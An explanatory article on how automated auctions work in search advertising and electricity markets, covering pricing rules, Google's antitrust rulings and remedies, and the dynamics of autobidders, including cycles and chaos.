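# Automated auctions at scale: from search advertising to the control of power supply

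## Auctions run by software: what they do and where they are used

An auction uses bids to decide who gets something and at what price. Each bid states what a participant would pay for an item or accept for supplying it. A fixed rule then turns the bids into an allocation (who gets or supplies how much) and a set of payments. This calculation is called clearing. A human auctioneer can clear the sale of a painting, but software is used when there are thousands of sales or when each sale involves hundreds of offers at once.

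Two industries rely on auction software around the clock, with very little human involvement. Advertising platforms auction the space beside search results every time someone searches. Electricity grid operators buy power from generators, batteries and customers willing to cut their use, in auctions that repeat every few minutes or even every few seconds. The two kinds of auction share much of their mathematics, but the consequences of a wrong answer are different.

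### How the price follows from the bids

Suppose three shops want the same advertising slot and bid $5, $4 and $2. Under a first-price rule, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid of $5. Under a second-price rule, the same shop wins but pays the runner-up's bid of $4. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026), a paper on bidding software, describes the second-price rule as widely adopted in online advertising.

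The rule matters because it changes how a sensible shop bids. Say the slot is worth $5 to the winner. Under the first-price rule, a bid of $5 leaves no gain, so the shop should bid less, and how much less depends on a guess about its rivals. Here $4.01 would have been ideal and $3.99 would have lost. Under the second-price rule, the shop does not need to guess, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. It may miss a worthwhile purchase if it bids below $5, and may win at a loss if it bids above. Bidding the true value is therefore the best policy whatever the others do. This argument applies to one auction taken alone. An advertiser with a fixed budget and thousands of auctions ahead also has to consider that money spent on this slot will not be available for a better one later.

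Electricity auctions need a rule for many identical units, and they usually run in reverse, with sellers competing and the lowest offers winning. Suppose a grid needs 100 megawatts for the next hour. Plant A offers 60 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, plant B offers 50 at $35, and plant C offers 40 at $90. The auction clears by accepting offers from the cheapest upward until they cover the need, so it takes all 60 megawatts from A, 40 of the 50 from B and none from C. Under a uniform-price rule, the last accepted offer, B's $35, sets the price for everyone. A receives $2,100 and B receives $1,400, so the hour costs $3,500.

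If each plant were paid its own offer, a rule known as pay-as-bid, A would stop offering at $20 and would instead try to guess B's offer and ask for slightly less. Paying A $20 instead of $35 would therefore bring the bill down to $2,600 only if the offers stayed the same. Market participants asked ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, what past prices would have been if more countries had already belonged to one of its shared markets. ENTSO-E's *European balancing platforms frequently asked questions* explains that nobody can usefully calculate this, because some countries used pay-as-bid at the time and bidders change their strategies when the pricing rule changes.

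Uniform pricing also has a weakness, because it gives seller A a good reason to offer at cost but does not give seller B the same reason. In the example, B could have asked for $89 and still sold its 40 megawatts, because C's offer was higher. The bill for the hour would then have been $8,900.

### Space on a page and power on a grid

Search advertising auctions sell places on a page of results. Google's help page *Auction* describes the steps. When someone searches, the system finds all ads whose keywords match, drops the ineligible ones (for instance, those that target another country), and keeps those with a high enough Ad Rank, a score that combines the bid with the quality of the ad and the context of the search. The remaining ads fill ranked positions on the page. An advertiser's bid is the most it would pay for a click, and according to Google the charge is often lower.

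Sometimes no ad qualifies and the page carries none, which Google treats as an ordinary result. Kantak (2020), a Google vice president, wrote in *How Google Search ads work* that 80 percent of searches over the previous four years had no ads at the top of the results, and that fewer than 5 percent had four. Those figures are old, but Google still states that most searches show no ads. Ads are more common on commercial searches. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries* reports a mid-2026 study by SE Ranking that found text ads on 29.45 percent of US commercial queries in Google's AI-generated answers. If a search auction fails outright, the user sees an ordinary page without ads, and the platform and an advertiser lose one small sale.

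Clearing a power market, unlike clearing an advertising auction, produces instructions to physical equipment. AEMC's *Coordinating the dispatch of power across the national electricity market* explains that Australian generators submit prices and quantities to AEMO, the system operator (the body that keeps a grid in balance and within its physical limits). Every five minutes, AEMO's software ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive and selects the lowest-cost mix that meets expected demand. All the selected generators receive the same market price. On Western Australia's separate grid, according to AEMO's *WEM Dispatch*, the calculation produces instructions that go to each facility "to enact physical dispatch" over the next five minutes. Dispatch means telling a generator, battery or load how much power to produce or use.

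The software must always produce a set of instructions, because supply has to match consumption at every moment. Sometimes the physical limits on the grid conflict, and a naive program would stop without an answer. AEMO's *Dispatch information* calls such a failure "unacceptable". The operator has therefore attached a penalty price to every limit in the calculation, high enough that the software breaks a limit only when it cannot meet them all. It then uses the penalties to choose the next-best set of instructions.

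An advertising auction can stop for a moment without anyone noticing, but an electricity auction must always produce a result that physical equipment can carry out. Advertising auctions have nonetheless become very dependable. Whether they are a good model for electricity auctions depends on which features make them dependable and which of those would also work for electricity.

### Bidder, auctioneer, operator

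"Automated auction" is a loose term because software can take any of three roles. As the bidder, it submits bids for an owner, either by fixed rules or by learning. As the auctioneer, it clears the auction. As the operator of the thing sold, it puts the result into effect by placing the ad on the page or changing the output of a power station. Each role can go wrong in its own way, and any one can be automated without the others.

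In advertising, software first took over choosing winners and setting prices, and then much of the bidding. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) describes how platforms historically ran a separate first-price or second-price auction for each keyword and each appearance of an ad. Advertisers could not manage so many auctions by hand, so platforms introduced autobidders, which take a goal from the advertiser, such as a budget or a target return, and set the individual bids. A common method is to multiply all of an advertiser's valuations by a single number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.8, a click worth $5 to the advertiser produces a bid of $4.

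The same company often fills all three roles. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an older arrangement in which a website announced a free slot through one intermediary, an independent exchange held the auction, and another intermediary bid for the advertisers. Large platforms now handle most of this chain themselves, owning the page, holding the auction and bidding on the advertiser's behalf. This is convenient, but the bidder then pursues the advertiser's goal only within the limits of the platform's own interest in revenue, which includes not driving users away with too many ads.

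Power markets tend to keep the roles separate. In PICASSO, a European balancing market, system operators buy last-minute increases or decreases in power by auction. Owners of power stations and batteries submit bids to their national operator, which forwards them. TransnetBW, one of the German operators, runs the clearing software for all the participants but not their grids, and each national operator activates the equipment in its own area. The whole process is automatic, triggered by a controller that continuously measures how far an area is out of balance. In a sister market called MARI, clearing is also automatic, but ENTSO-E points out that a person at the operator decides whether to call on the reserves.

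The idea of giving all three roles in a power system to software agents is about twenty years old. On 30 November 2006 Wade Troxell and Gerald Gibson filed a US patent application for an agent-based auction system to allocate distributed energy resources, which are small generators, batteries and adjustable loads spread across many sites. *Agent Based Auction System and Method for Allocating Distributed Energy Resources* (Troxell and Gibson, 2007) proposed a hierarchy in which an agent at each site would represent the site's owner. Agents for the local substation, the utility and the system operator would sit above the sites, with auctions at each level.

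The proposal allowed Dutch auctions, in which the price starts high and falls until some agent accepts it. An agent buying power would instead announce a low price and raise it until another agent offered to supply. If the price crossed a set limit first, the offer would lapse. Troxell and Gibson wanted the agents to act autonomously and in real time. A site agent could post an auction, bid in another agent's, start a local generator or switch off unimportant lighting. A substation agent could also change the electrical connections between sites after a fault.

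The applicants argued that central control would never realize the full benefit of small resources, because these have to respond quickly to local conditions. Their application shows how early the idea existed, but it doesn't show that the idea works, because it describes a design and not a running system. Google Patents lists the Troxell and Gibson application as abandoned, with the caveat that this status is an assumption and not a legal finding. The Australian and European markets described above all clear their bids centrally instead.

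### How often these auctions run

Google does not publish a count of its auctions. The nearest figure is its number of searches, which *AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) put at more than 5 trillion a year, or about 14 billion a day, based on internal company data from January 2025. A year later the company was still using a figure of about five trillion and described the volume as growing (Daily Tribune, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, searches rose at their fastest yearly rate in five years, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors, according to *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala). Five trillion searches a year is therefore best read as a minimum.

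Google probably holds more auctions than it handles searches. It holds separate auctions for different locations on the page, so one search can set off several, and it also holds auctions when people visit other websites that carry its ads. Many of these auctions end with nothing sold.

Published figures for electricity auctions count runs of the clearing software. *Balancing Platforms Stakeholder Workshop* (ENTSO-E, 2025) gives the figures for the European balancing markets. Australia's national market has dispatched power every five minutes since it opened in 1998, according to AEMO's *5ms factsheet*. Europe also holds a much larger auction each day for power to be delivered the next day. SDAC (2025), the project that joins the national day-ahead markets, switched this auction to quarter-hour periods from 1 October 2025.

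| Auction | What the figure counts | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search advertising | Searches, each with one or more auctions | about 14 billion | more than 5 trillion |
| PICASSO (Europe, automatic reserves) | Clearing runs, one every 4 seconds | 21,600 | about 7.8 million |
| Australian national market | Dispatch runs, one every 5 minutes | 288 | about 105,000 |
| MARI (Europe, manually activated reserves) | Scheduled clearing runs, one every 15 minutes | 96 | about 35,000 |
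| European hourly reserve market | Clearing runs, one an hour | 24 | 8,760 |
| European day-ahead market | Auctions, each covering 96 quarter-hours | 1 | 365 |

These rows are not ranked by importance. Google handles about 630,000 searches in the four seconds between two PICASSO runs, but a search auction only fills a few places on one person's screen. Each PICASSO run takes into account the bids and needs of all the participating grid operators together, along with the spare capacity on the lines between them.

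Google's search revenue was $63.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Alphabet and Amazon earnings review and outlook* (Otto, 2026). Divided by a quarter of the annual searches, that is roughly five cents per search. Searches that carry ads must bring in more, perhaps several times more, but each is still a very small transaction.

The software that runs power auctions calculates much faster than the equipment can respond, so computing speed is not the main constraint. ENTSO-E reports that each PICASSO run takes less than a second of computing time, while a power station or battery has five minutes to deliver the full amount requested. In those five minutes, the software recalculates 75 times. ENTSO-E says the cycle is short because the need for balancing power keeps changing and frequent updates make delivery smoother. ENTSO-E's *PICASSO IGCC Stakeholder Workshop* (2023) reports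 that by November 2023, about seventeen months after its launch, PICASSO had completed more than 11 million clearings with 100% availability. Availability measures only whether the optimizer was running, and a run that finishes on time can still produce a bad price.

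## How a search-advertising auction works, from query to payment

A search auction takes a fraction of a second, but advertisers pay only if the searcher clicks on their ad. The platform therefore has to compare bids for clicks that may not happen. It does this using its own predictions of how likely each ad is to be clicked, which give it a good deal of influence over the price.

### One auction, step by step

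Suppose someone searches for hiking boots. The platform matches keywords and drops the ineligible ads, leaving three advertisers, A, B and C. The page has room for two ads.

The platform then predicts how likely the searcher is to click on each ad, using a model trained on past clicks. This prediction is the main part of what platforms call an ad's quality. An ad with a quality of 0.05 should get about five clicks for every 100 times it appears. Google's measure also includes factors such as how useful the advertiser's web page is, and the company doesn't publish the formula.

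The platform ranks the ads by multiplying each bid by the ad's quality. The result is the revenue the platform could expect from showing the ad once if the advertiser paid its full bid. A offers the most per click, but B's ad attracts so many more clicks that B comes first.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Quality | Score | Place | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $3.00 | 0.08 | 0.24 | First | 0.20 ÷ 0.08 = $2.50 |
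| A | $4.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Second | 0.12 ÷ 0.05 = $2.40 |
| C | $2.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Not shown | None |

The last column follows the payment rule of the generalized second-price auction, in which each winner pays the least that would have kept its position:

price per click = score of the next ad ÷ the winner's own quality

B needs a score of 0.20 to match A. Its quality is 0.08, so a bid of $2.50 is enough, and B pays that instead of the $3.00 it bid. Improving an ad can also win it a higher position at the same price. If A rewrote its ad and doubled its quality to 0.10, its score would rise to 0.40. A would then take first place and pay 0.24 ÷ 0.10, or $2.40 a click, the same as it paid for second place.

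Before showing any ads, the platform checks each one against a reserve price, the minimum it will accept, which here can be a minimum score. A minimum of 0.10 would change nothing. A minimum of 0.15 would exclude C, which was not going to appear anyway, and would replace C's score in the calculation of A's price, raising that price from $2.40 to $3.00 a click (0.15 ÷ 0.05). A minimum of 0.22 would exclude A as well. B's price would rise to $2.75, but the platform would earn nothing from A. A reserve price can therefore raise revenue without excluding any ad that would have won, but a reserve that is too high leaves space unsold. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2011) reports a large field experiment at Yahoo in which reserves based on auction theory raised revenue substantially.

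The page then appears, with B's ad above A's. The platform charges B $2.50 if the searcher clicks on B's ad, and charges no one if the searcher clicks on neither ad.

### How the second-price rule arose

The first large search auctions charged advertisers what they bid. GoTo.com, later renamed Overture, began selling ranked places this way in the late 1990s. The highest bidder got the top place, and advertisers could see each other's bids and change their own at any time.

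Bids under this arrangement never settled. Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks a day and the second place 60. Two shops each value a click at $5, and a third advertiser always bids $1. One shop bids $1.01 to beat the third advertiser. The other bids $1.02 to take the top place, the first responds with $1.03, and the bids rise a cent at a time. At about $2.60, bidding higher stops being worthwhile, because a shop can earn just as much by dropping to second place and paying $1.01. When one shop does this, the other cuts its bid to $1.02, which is enough to keep the top place, and the bids start rising again.

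In *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) found this sawtooth pattern in Overture's bidding data from 2002 and 2003. They estimated that Overture might have earned more if it could have prevented this behavior. The cycles also favored the advertiser whose software changed bids fastest.

Google introduced the generalized second-price rule for its search ads in February 2002, and Overture later adopted it. Under this rule, an advertiser in first place gains nothing by cutting its bid to just above the runner-up's, because it already pays only the minimum needed to keep its place. This removed the main reason for constantly making small changes to bids, but Edelman and Ostrovsky still found strategic bidding on both search engines after the change.

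### Why honest bidding is still not the best policy

In a second-price auction for a single item, bidders do best by bidding their true value. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) showed that this no longer holds when such an auction sells several ad positions, because a lower bid can move an advertiser to a slightly worse position at a much lower price.

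B is in this position. Suppose the bids in the table are what a click is worth to each advertiser, and any ad gets half as many clicks in second place as in first. Over 1,000 searches, B's ad gets 80 clicks in first place. B pays $2.50 per click and each click is worth $3.00 to it, so it gains $40. If B bids $2.00 instead, its score falls to 0.16 and A moves ahead of it. B then gets 40 clicks but pays 0.12 ÷ 0.08, or $1.50, for each, so its gain rises to $60. The platform's revenue falls from $260 to $220.

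The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, long known to economists, avoids this problem by charging each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Without B, A would take the top place and get 50 clicks worth $200, and C would take the second place and get 30 clicks worth $60. With B in the top place, A gets 25 clicks worth $100 and C gets nothing. B therefore costs the others $160 and pays that amount, or $2.00 for each of its 80 clicks, which leaves it a gain of $80. If B bid low and took second place, it would pay $60 for clicks worth $120 and gain $60. B does better by bidding honestly, and the same holds for every bidder, whatever the others do.

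| Rule and bids | B pays per click | A pays per click | B's gain per 1,000 searches | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized second price, everyone honest | $2.50 | $2.40 | $40 | $260 |
| Generalized second price, B bids $2.00 | $1.50 (second place) | $3.20 (first place) | $60 | $220 |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, everyone honest | $2.00 | $2.40 | $80 | $220 |
| Generalized second price, A bids $3.20 | $2.00 | $2.40 | $80 | $220 |

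The last row shows how the two rules can produce the same payments. If A bids $3.20 instead of $4.00, B pays $2.00, just as it would under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, and neither can gain by changing its bid. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz proved that the generalized second-price auction always has a stable outcome with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. Other outcomes are also stable in this example, since A could bid up to $3.60, raising B's price to $2.25, before B would prefer second place. The outcome that matches Vickrey-Clarke-Groves brings the platform the least money of all stable outcomes in which no advertiser would rather have the place next to its own at that place's price.

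Hal Varian, who was Google's chief economist, independently reached similar results in *Position Auctions* (2007) and found that they described the prices in Google's auction reasonably well. But the theory assumes that advertisers know a lot about each other and that their bids have settled, and it explains little about how bids reach that point. Most advertisers now use an autobidder to find a good bid.

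Search platforms did not adopt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, even though advertisers do best under it by bidding their true value. The rule is harder to explain to advertisers. It also charges less for the same bids, so a platform that switched would lose revenue until advertisers learned to raise their bids. In the example, A would have to raise its bid from $3.20 back to $4.00.

### The auctioneer's own interest

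Unlike the auctioneer described so far, a search platform has a financial interest in the result, because it sells its own space and keeps the revenue. It also produces the quality estimates that determine the price. B pays $2.50 because the platform puts A's quality at 0.05. If the platform used 0.055 instead, A's score would be 0.22 and B would pay $2.75, which is 10 percent more, with no change in the bids, the ads or their order on the page.

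B could not easily detect this. An advertiser knows its own bid and what it paid, but it cannot see the score that set the price. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) shows that second-price auctions have this weakness in general, because the auctioneer can overstate the runner-up's bid without any bidder noticing. In a first-price auction the winner can check its bill against its own bid, but returning to that older rule would bring back the guessing and the cycles.

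Platforms frequently revise their prediction models, and better predictions also change prices, so a change to a quality estimate isn't necessarily manipulation. The US government's case against Google over search gave outsiders an unusual chance to learn which changes the company had made and why. In closing slides from the Department of Justice, Varian agrees that a monopolist could influence an auction's outcome through its algorithm: "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer."

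Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results. The violation was paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. High ad prices were evidence of monopoly power, not a separate offense. Mehta found that Google could raise those prices without meaningful competitive restraint, and that it did so with adjustments its staff called "pricing knobs".

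One of them, squashing, made the runner-up more competitive so that the winner paid more, much like the change from 0.05 to 0.055 above. Another swapped the two leading ads at random when their scores were close, which gave advertisers a reason to bid well above their rivals. Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's ads business, testified that changes to the auction had raised prices by as much as 5 percent for the average advertiser, and perhaps by 10 percent for some queries.

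Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary auction noise. The court found that Google "took pains to make it virtually imperceptible", according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*. Skift (2024) quotes Judge Mehta's view that only a possible outcry from advertisers and bad publicity seemed to hold Google back, and that many advertisers did not realize Google was responsible for the changes. Such increases are easy to hide in automated auctions because prices change constantly and without announcement.

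Google did not deny that prices had risen. Its lawyer, John Schmidtlein, argued that prices also rise in competitive markets and that the government had to connect the increases to exclusionary conduct. Digiday's *Google's antitrust trial spotlights search ads* reports a further argument, that Google has great difficulty judging what a winning ad is worth to the advertiser. This argument has some merit, because a seller that does not know what its product is worth to buyers has to experiment with prices, and an increase may partly reflect ads that bring in more customers. But Mehta was skeptical that Google didn't understand its own software, and the finding that it raised prices without regard to ad quality or rivals' prices counts against this explanation for the increases.

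### When one company works for both sides

A second case concerned ad space on other companies' websites. Websites offered this space through DFP, Google's software for publishers. DFP could offer it on AdX, Google's exchange, where many of the bids came from advertisers using Google's buying tools, AdWords and DV360. According to *Welcome to the Sell-Side world!*, a set of internal Google slides from 2019, Google usually kept 20 cents of each dollar that an advertiser spent on the exchange and passed 80 cents to the website.

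The slides also show how much the buying side could affect the selling side. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, revenue growth from open auctions on websites rose from 13 percent in the third quarter of 2018 to 31 percent in the fourth. Google's staff attributed this to a change in how DV360 bid. The change may also have helped advertisers, though the slides do not show whether it did. Google bid on the advertisers' behalf, but it also gained when more of their money went through its exchange.

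In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and for ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. She rejected a third claim, about tools for advertisers. Google said it had won half the case and would appeal the other half.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) names three of the policies at issue. First Look gave AdX a chance to buy ad space before other exchanges could compete for it. Last Look let AdX see the best competing price before it bid, so if a rival exchange offered $2.00, AdX could win with $2.01 even when its own bidder would have paid $3.00. Google dropped Last Look in 2019, when it moved AdX to first-price auctions. At the same time, it introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped websites from setting a higher reserve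 price for Google than for other buyers. Some websites had used higher reserves to protect themselves against Google's advantages, and the new rules removed that protection.

### Remedies and appeals in late 2026

Neither judge broke up the company. In the search case, Mehta refused in September 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser. For the ad auction, he required disclosure. Southern explains in *Google quietly raised ad prices court orders more transparency* that Google must send monthly reports of all changes to its text ad auction to the plaintiffs and a technical committee. Google must say which changes it considers material, and either attach a public notice or explain why none is needed. The requirement targets the imperceptible price increases that Mehta described, but it does not cap prices or forbid Google from using its pricing knobs. Advertisers do not receive the full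 reports.

Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the verdict thrown out, arguing mainly that "[c]ompetition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedies, where Google says the government is demanding more than the judge intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

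In the advertising technology case, the government asked Brinkema to order the sale of AdX. Its lawyers warned that Google could otherwise "manipulate computer algorithms" in ways too difficult to detect. Google replied that a break-up would endanger a system that handles 55 million requests per second, a figure from its court filings cited in ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). On 2 September 2026 Brinkema declined to order the sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She also declined to make Google publish the code for DFP's auction logic, according to Rijo (2026) in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*.

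Instead she ordered Google to change its conduct. Google must connect its exchange and its publisher software to Prebid, an open-source system that lets several exchanges bid for the same space. AdX must also submit real-time bids to competing publisher software. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work and promised that AdWords would not discriminate in its bidding. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, though the government had asked for fifteen. Montoya points out that the data-sharing and interoperability orders leave out DV360, the tool whose bidding change preceded the 2018 jump in revenue.

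Whether this is enough depends on what the monitor can see. Rules on connections between systems are fairly easy to check, because the operator of a rival exchange will notice if it receives no requests. A small bias in how a tool bids, or in how an auction scores an ad, is much harder to find, and the search case suggests that people outside the company may miss it for years. Power markets commonly have independent monitors with access to the bids. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, which has looked at the same conduct, disagrees with Brinkema and thinks that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem. The US government may also challenge her refusal to order a sale. It welcomed the ruling in September but left room for an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves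 Room For Appeal*.

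## Automated bidders and whether their interaction settles down

Google's DV360 and similar tools bid for many advertisers at once. Even if such a tool favors none of them, other software is changing its bids at the same time, and each change alters the prices everyone else pays. The bids may eventually settle, or they may keep changing in response to one another indefinitely. Which happens, and how much it matters to advertisers, depends on how the software adjusts its bids.

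### What the advertiser hands over

*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical instruction to an autobidder: get as many clicks as possible while spending at most $1,000 a day (the budget), paying at most $2 a click on average (the return-on-spend target), and never paying more than $10 for a single click (the cap on each bid).

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) suggests one reason such goals are popular. An advertiser can compare its total spending with its total sales without knowing anything about the auctions. To check whether the software had maximized profit, the advertiser would need to know how every auction would have turned out at other bids.

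The software has to predict how likely each click is to lead to a sale, forecast the clicks and costs that different bids would bring, and then choose the bids. For an advertiser willing to pay up to $2 per sale on average, the last task is this problem:

maximize Σ v·x, subject to τ · Σ p ≤ Σ v·x

The sums run over all the auctions. In each auction, v is the chance that a click produces a sale, x is the expected number of clicks, and p is the expected payment. The target τ is 0.5 sales per dollar. Dividing every v by τ converts it into dollars, so a click with a one-in-ten chance of a sale is worth 20 cents. The constraint is then simply that total payments must not exceed total value.

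This goal leads to different bids from those of a buyer who wants the most profit. Suppose four clicks are for sale in separate second-price auctions:

| Click | Value to the advertiser | Highest rival bid | Rival bid ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | $5 | $4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | $6 | $9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | $4 | $8 | 2.0 |

If the autobidder bids its true values, it wins the first two clicks, which are worth $9 and cost $6. That leaves $3 of slack (value minus payment). If it instead bids 1.6 times each value, it also wins the third click, paying $9 for a click worth $6. It then gets $15 of value for $15, which still meets the target.

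The 1.6 is the bid multiplier. In a second-price auction, a single multiplier is enough to get the most value when each click is a small part of the total, because it wins the clicks that are cheapest relative to their value. The multiplier is normally 1 or more when the bidder has a return target, and between 0 and 1 when it only has to keep spending within a budget. Search engines use generalized second-price auctions, where a single multiplier is also common but not always the best strategy. Most of the theory below assumes ordinary second-price auctions.

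### How the multiplier changes

The right multiplier depends on rivals' bids, which keep changing, so the autobidder has to find it by trial and error. A simple rule uses the slack from the latest period:

new multiplier = old multiplier + η × slack

The multiplier rises when the return is better than the target, since the slack is then positive, and falls when the return is short of it. The step size η determines how strongly the software reacts. Paes Leme and colleagues studied a version in which the multiplier changes continuously, at a rate equal to the slack.

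Under this rule, the total change in the multiplier equals the slack accumulated so far. If the multiplier stays between 1 and 4, the accumulated slack can never exceed 3 in either direction. After 1,000 periods, the average per period is therefore within 0.003 of the target, even if the multiplier never settles.

Budget pacing applies the same idea to spending. In the algorithm that Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) analyzed in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, the software divides the budget evenly to get a target for each period. It stores a number μ, which is never negative, and bids value ÷ (1 + μ). After each period it updates μ:

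new μ = old μ + ε × (actual spending − target spending)

ε is the step size. Suppose a click is worth $5, the spending target is $10 an hour and ε is 0.05. If μ starts at 0.25, the bid is $4.00. If the campaign spends $14 in the next hour, μ rises to 0.45 and the bid drops to $3.45. If it then spends only $4 in the hour after that, μ falls to 0.15 and the bid rises to $4.35.

Automated bidders can pace their spending with feedback control, much as a thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heating without a model of the whole building. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a common refinement, the PID controller, which responds to the current gap between target and actual spending, the accumulated gap, and how fast the gap is changing. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) instead proposes hysteresis control, which avoids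 constantly correcting small errors.

Afiouni and Kroer (2026) report in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* that platforms usually separate the spending plan from the controller that follows it, citing systems at LinkedIn and Twitter. Some platforms instead use throttling, which leaves the bids unchanged and enters the advertiser in only a fraction of the auctions. Lucier and colleagues designed an algorithm for advertisers with both a budget and a return target. It keeps a separate number for each limit, always uses the lower of the two resulting bids, and then updates both numbers.

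A larger step size gets the multiplier to the right value sooner but can overshoot it. Speed matters because, as *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) points out, the advertiser gets poor results until the multiplier is right. Heaters and batteries that respond to a power price involve the same trade-off, with physical consequences.

### Cycles and multiple outcomes

One autobidder in a steady market can find its multiplier fairly easily. When several adjust at once, each one's bids set the prices that others pay, so the right multiplier for each keeps changing. At an equilibrium, every autobidder stays within its limits and none could do better by changing its multiplier.

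Finding an equilibrium can be extremely hard. For budget pacing in second-price auctions, computing even a rough approximation is PPAD-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (Huang, Liu and Yan, 2026) proves that exact equilibria with return targets are as hard to compute as exact equilibria of general three-player games, even if no item interests more than two bidders and no bidder wants more than four items. A simple bidding rule that always led quickly to equilibrium would be a fast method, so probably none exists. These are worst-case results, though, and equilibria may be much easier to find in ordinary markets.

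Paes Leme and colleagues studied how the bids change over time. In their simplest example, two shops, A and B, compete for two ad slots. Each values its preferred slot at $2 and the other slot at $1. If both multipliers are 2, each shop wins its preferred slot and pays $2, exactly what the slot is worth to it. But if A's multiplier rises even slightly, to 2.1, B pays $2.10 for a slot worth $2 and has to lower its multiplier. That makes A's slot cheaper, so A raises its multiplier further. Eventually B's multiplier falls to 1 and A wins both slots, paying the $3 that they are worth to it. If B's multiplier had been slightly higher than A's at the start, B would have won both.

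This market settles, but the final result depends on a tiny early difference. It produces only $3 of value, while giving each shop its preferred slot would have produced $4. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two autobidders always settle if their multipliers stay bounded and each item is a small part of the market.

With three bidders, the bids can cycle forever. Suppose three shops each win one slot at a price set by the next-best bid. Shop 1 sets shop 2's price, shop 2 sets shop 3's, and shop 3 sets shop 1's. If shop 1 raises its multiplier, shop 2 pays more and cuts its own. Shop 3 then pays less and raises its multiplier, which increases shop 1's price and makes shop 1 cut its multiplier. That cut sets off the opposite changes around the ring. In the simulations, every ring with an odd number of bidders cycled like this. In rings with an even number, the effect on the first bidder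 reinforces its original change, so the bids settled in one of two stable states, with high and low multipliers alternating from one bidder to the next.

Nine bidders in three connected rings produced quasi-periodic motion, which combines two rhythms whose periods never line up exactly. The multipliers never repeat but follow a smooth and fairly predictable pattern. Paes Leme and colleagues also proved that autobidders can reproduce any linear dynamical system, which means that both cycles and quasi-periodic motion can occur. They built logic gates out of bidders and items. For any logic circuit, there is a market whose stable states match the circuit's consistent settings. If the circuit has no consistent settings, the market cannot settle.

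The payment rule also affects whether bids settle. In one simulated market, Paes Leme and colleagues made winners pay a mixture of their own bid and the runner-up's. The bids stopped cycling when the runner-up's bid made up less than about 85 percent of the mixture. Under a pure first-price rule, every such market settles with all multipliers at 1. Overture's first-price auctions had sawtooth cycles because the bidding software there cut bids to save money whenever it could keep the same position, whereas the autobidders in this model use any savings to buy more clicks. They are also restricted to a single multiplier, which may not be their best strategy under a first-price rule.

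### From cycles to chaos

A chaotic system is harder to predict than a cycling one. It follows exact rules and stays within bounds, but a tiny difference in starting point grows until two systems that began almost identically behave completely differently. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) showed that autobidders with return targets can be chaotic.

Anagnostides and colleagues' continuous-time result uses Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit whose voltages and current are known to vary chaotically. They designed a set of items, values and reserve prices that makes the bidders' multipliers behave like those voltages and current. This was difficult mainly because an autobidder that raises its multiplier usually raises its rivals' prices, which lowers their multipliers, whereas in the circuit an increase in one quantity can increase another. They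 therefore gave each main bidder a partner whose multiplier stays close to 3 minus the bidder's own. When the bidder's multiplier rises, its partner's falls, which lowers a third bidder's prices and lets that bidder's multiplier rise.

They proved that the imitation can be as accurate as desired, and checked numerically that the small remaining error does not destroy the chaos. In their simulation, nearby paths separated at a rate of about 0.142, so a small difference grew by a factor of about 2.7 every seven units of time. Smaller steps cannot remove this kind of chaos, because the model runs in continuous time, but the chaos does require a very carefully arranged market.

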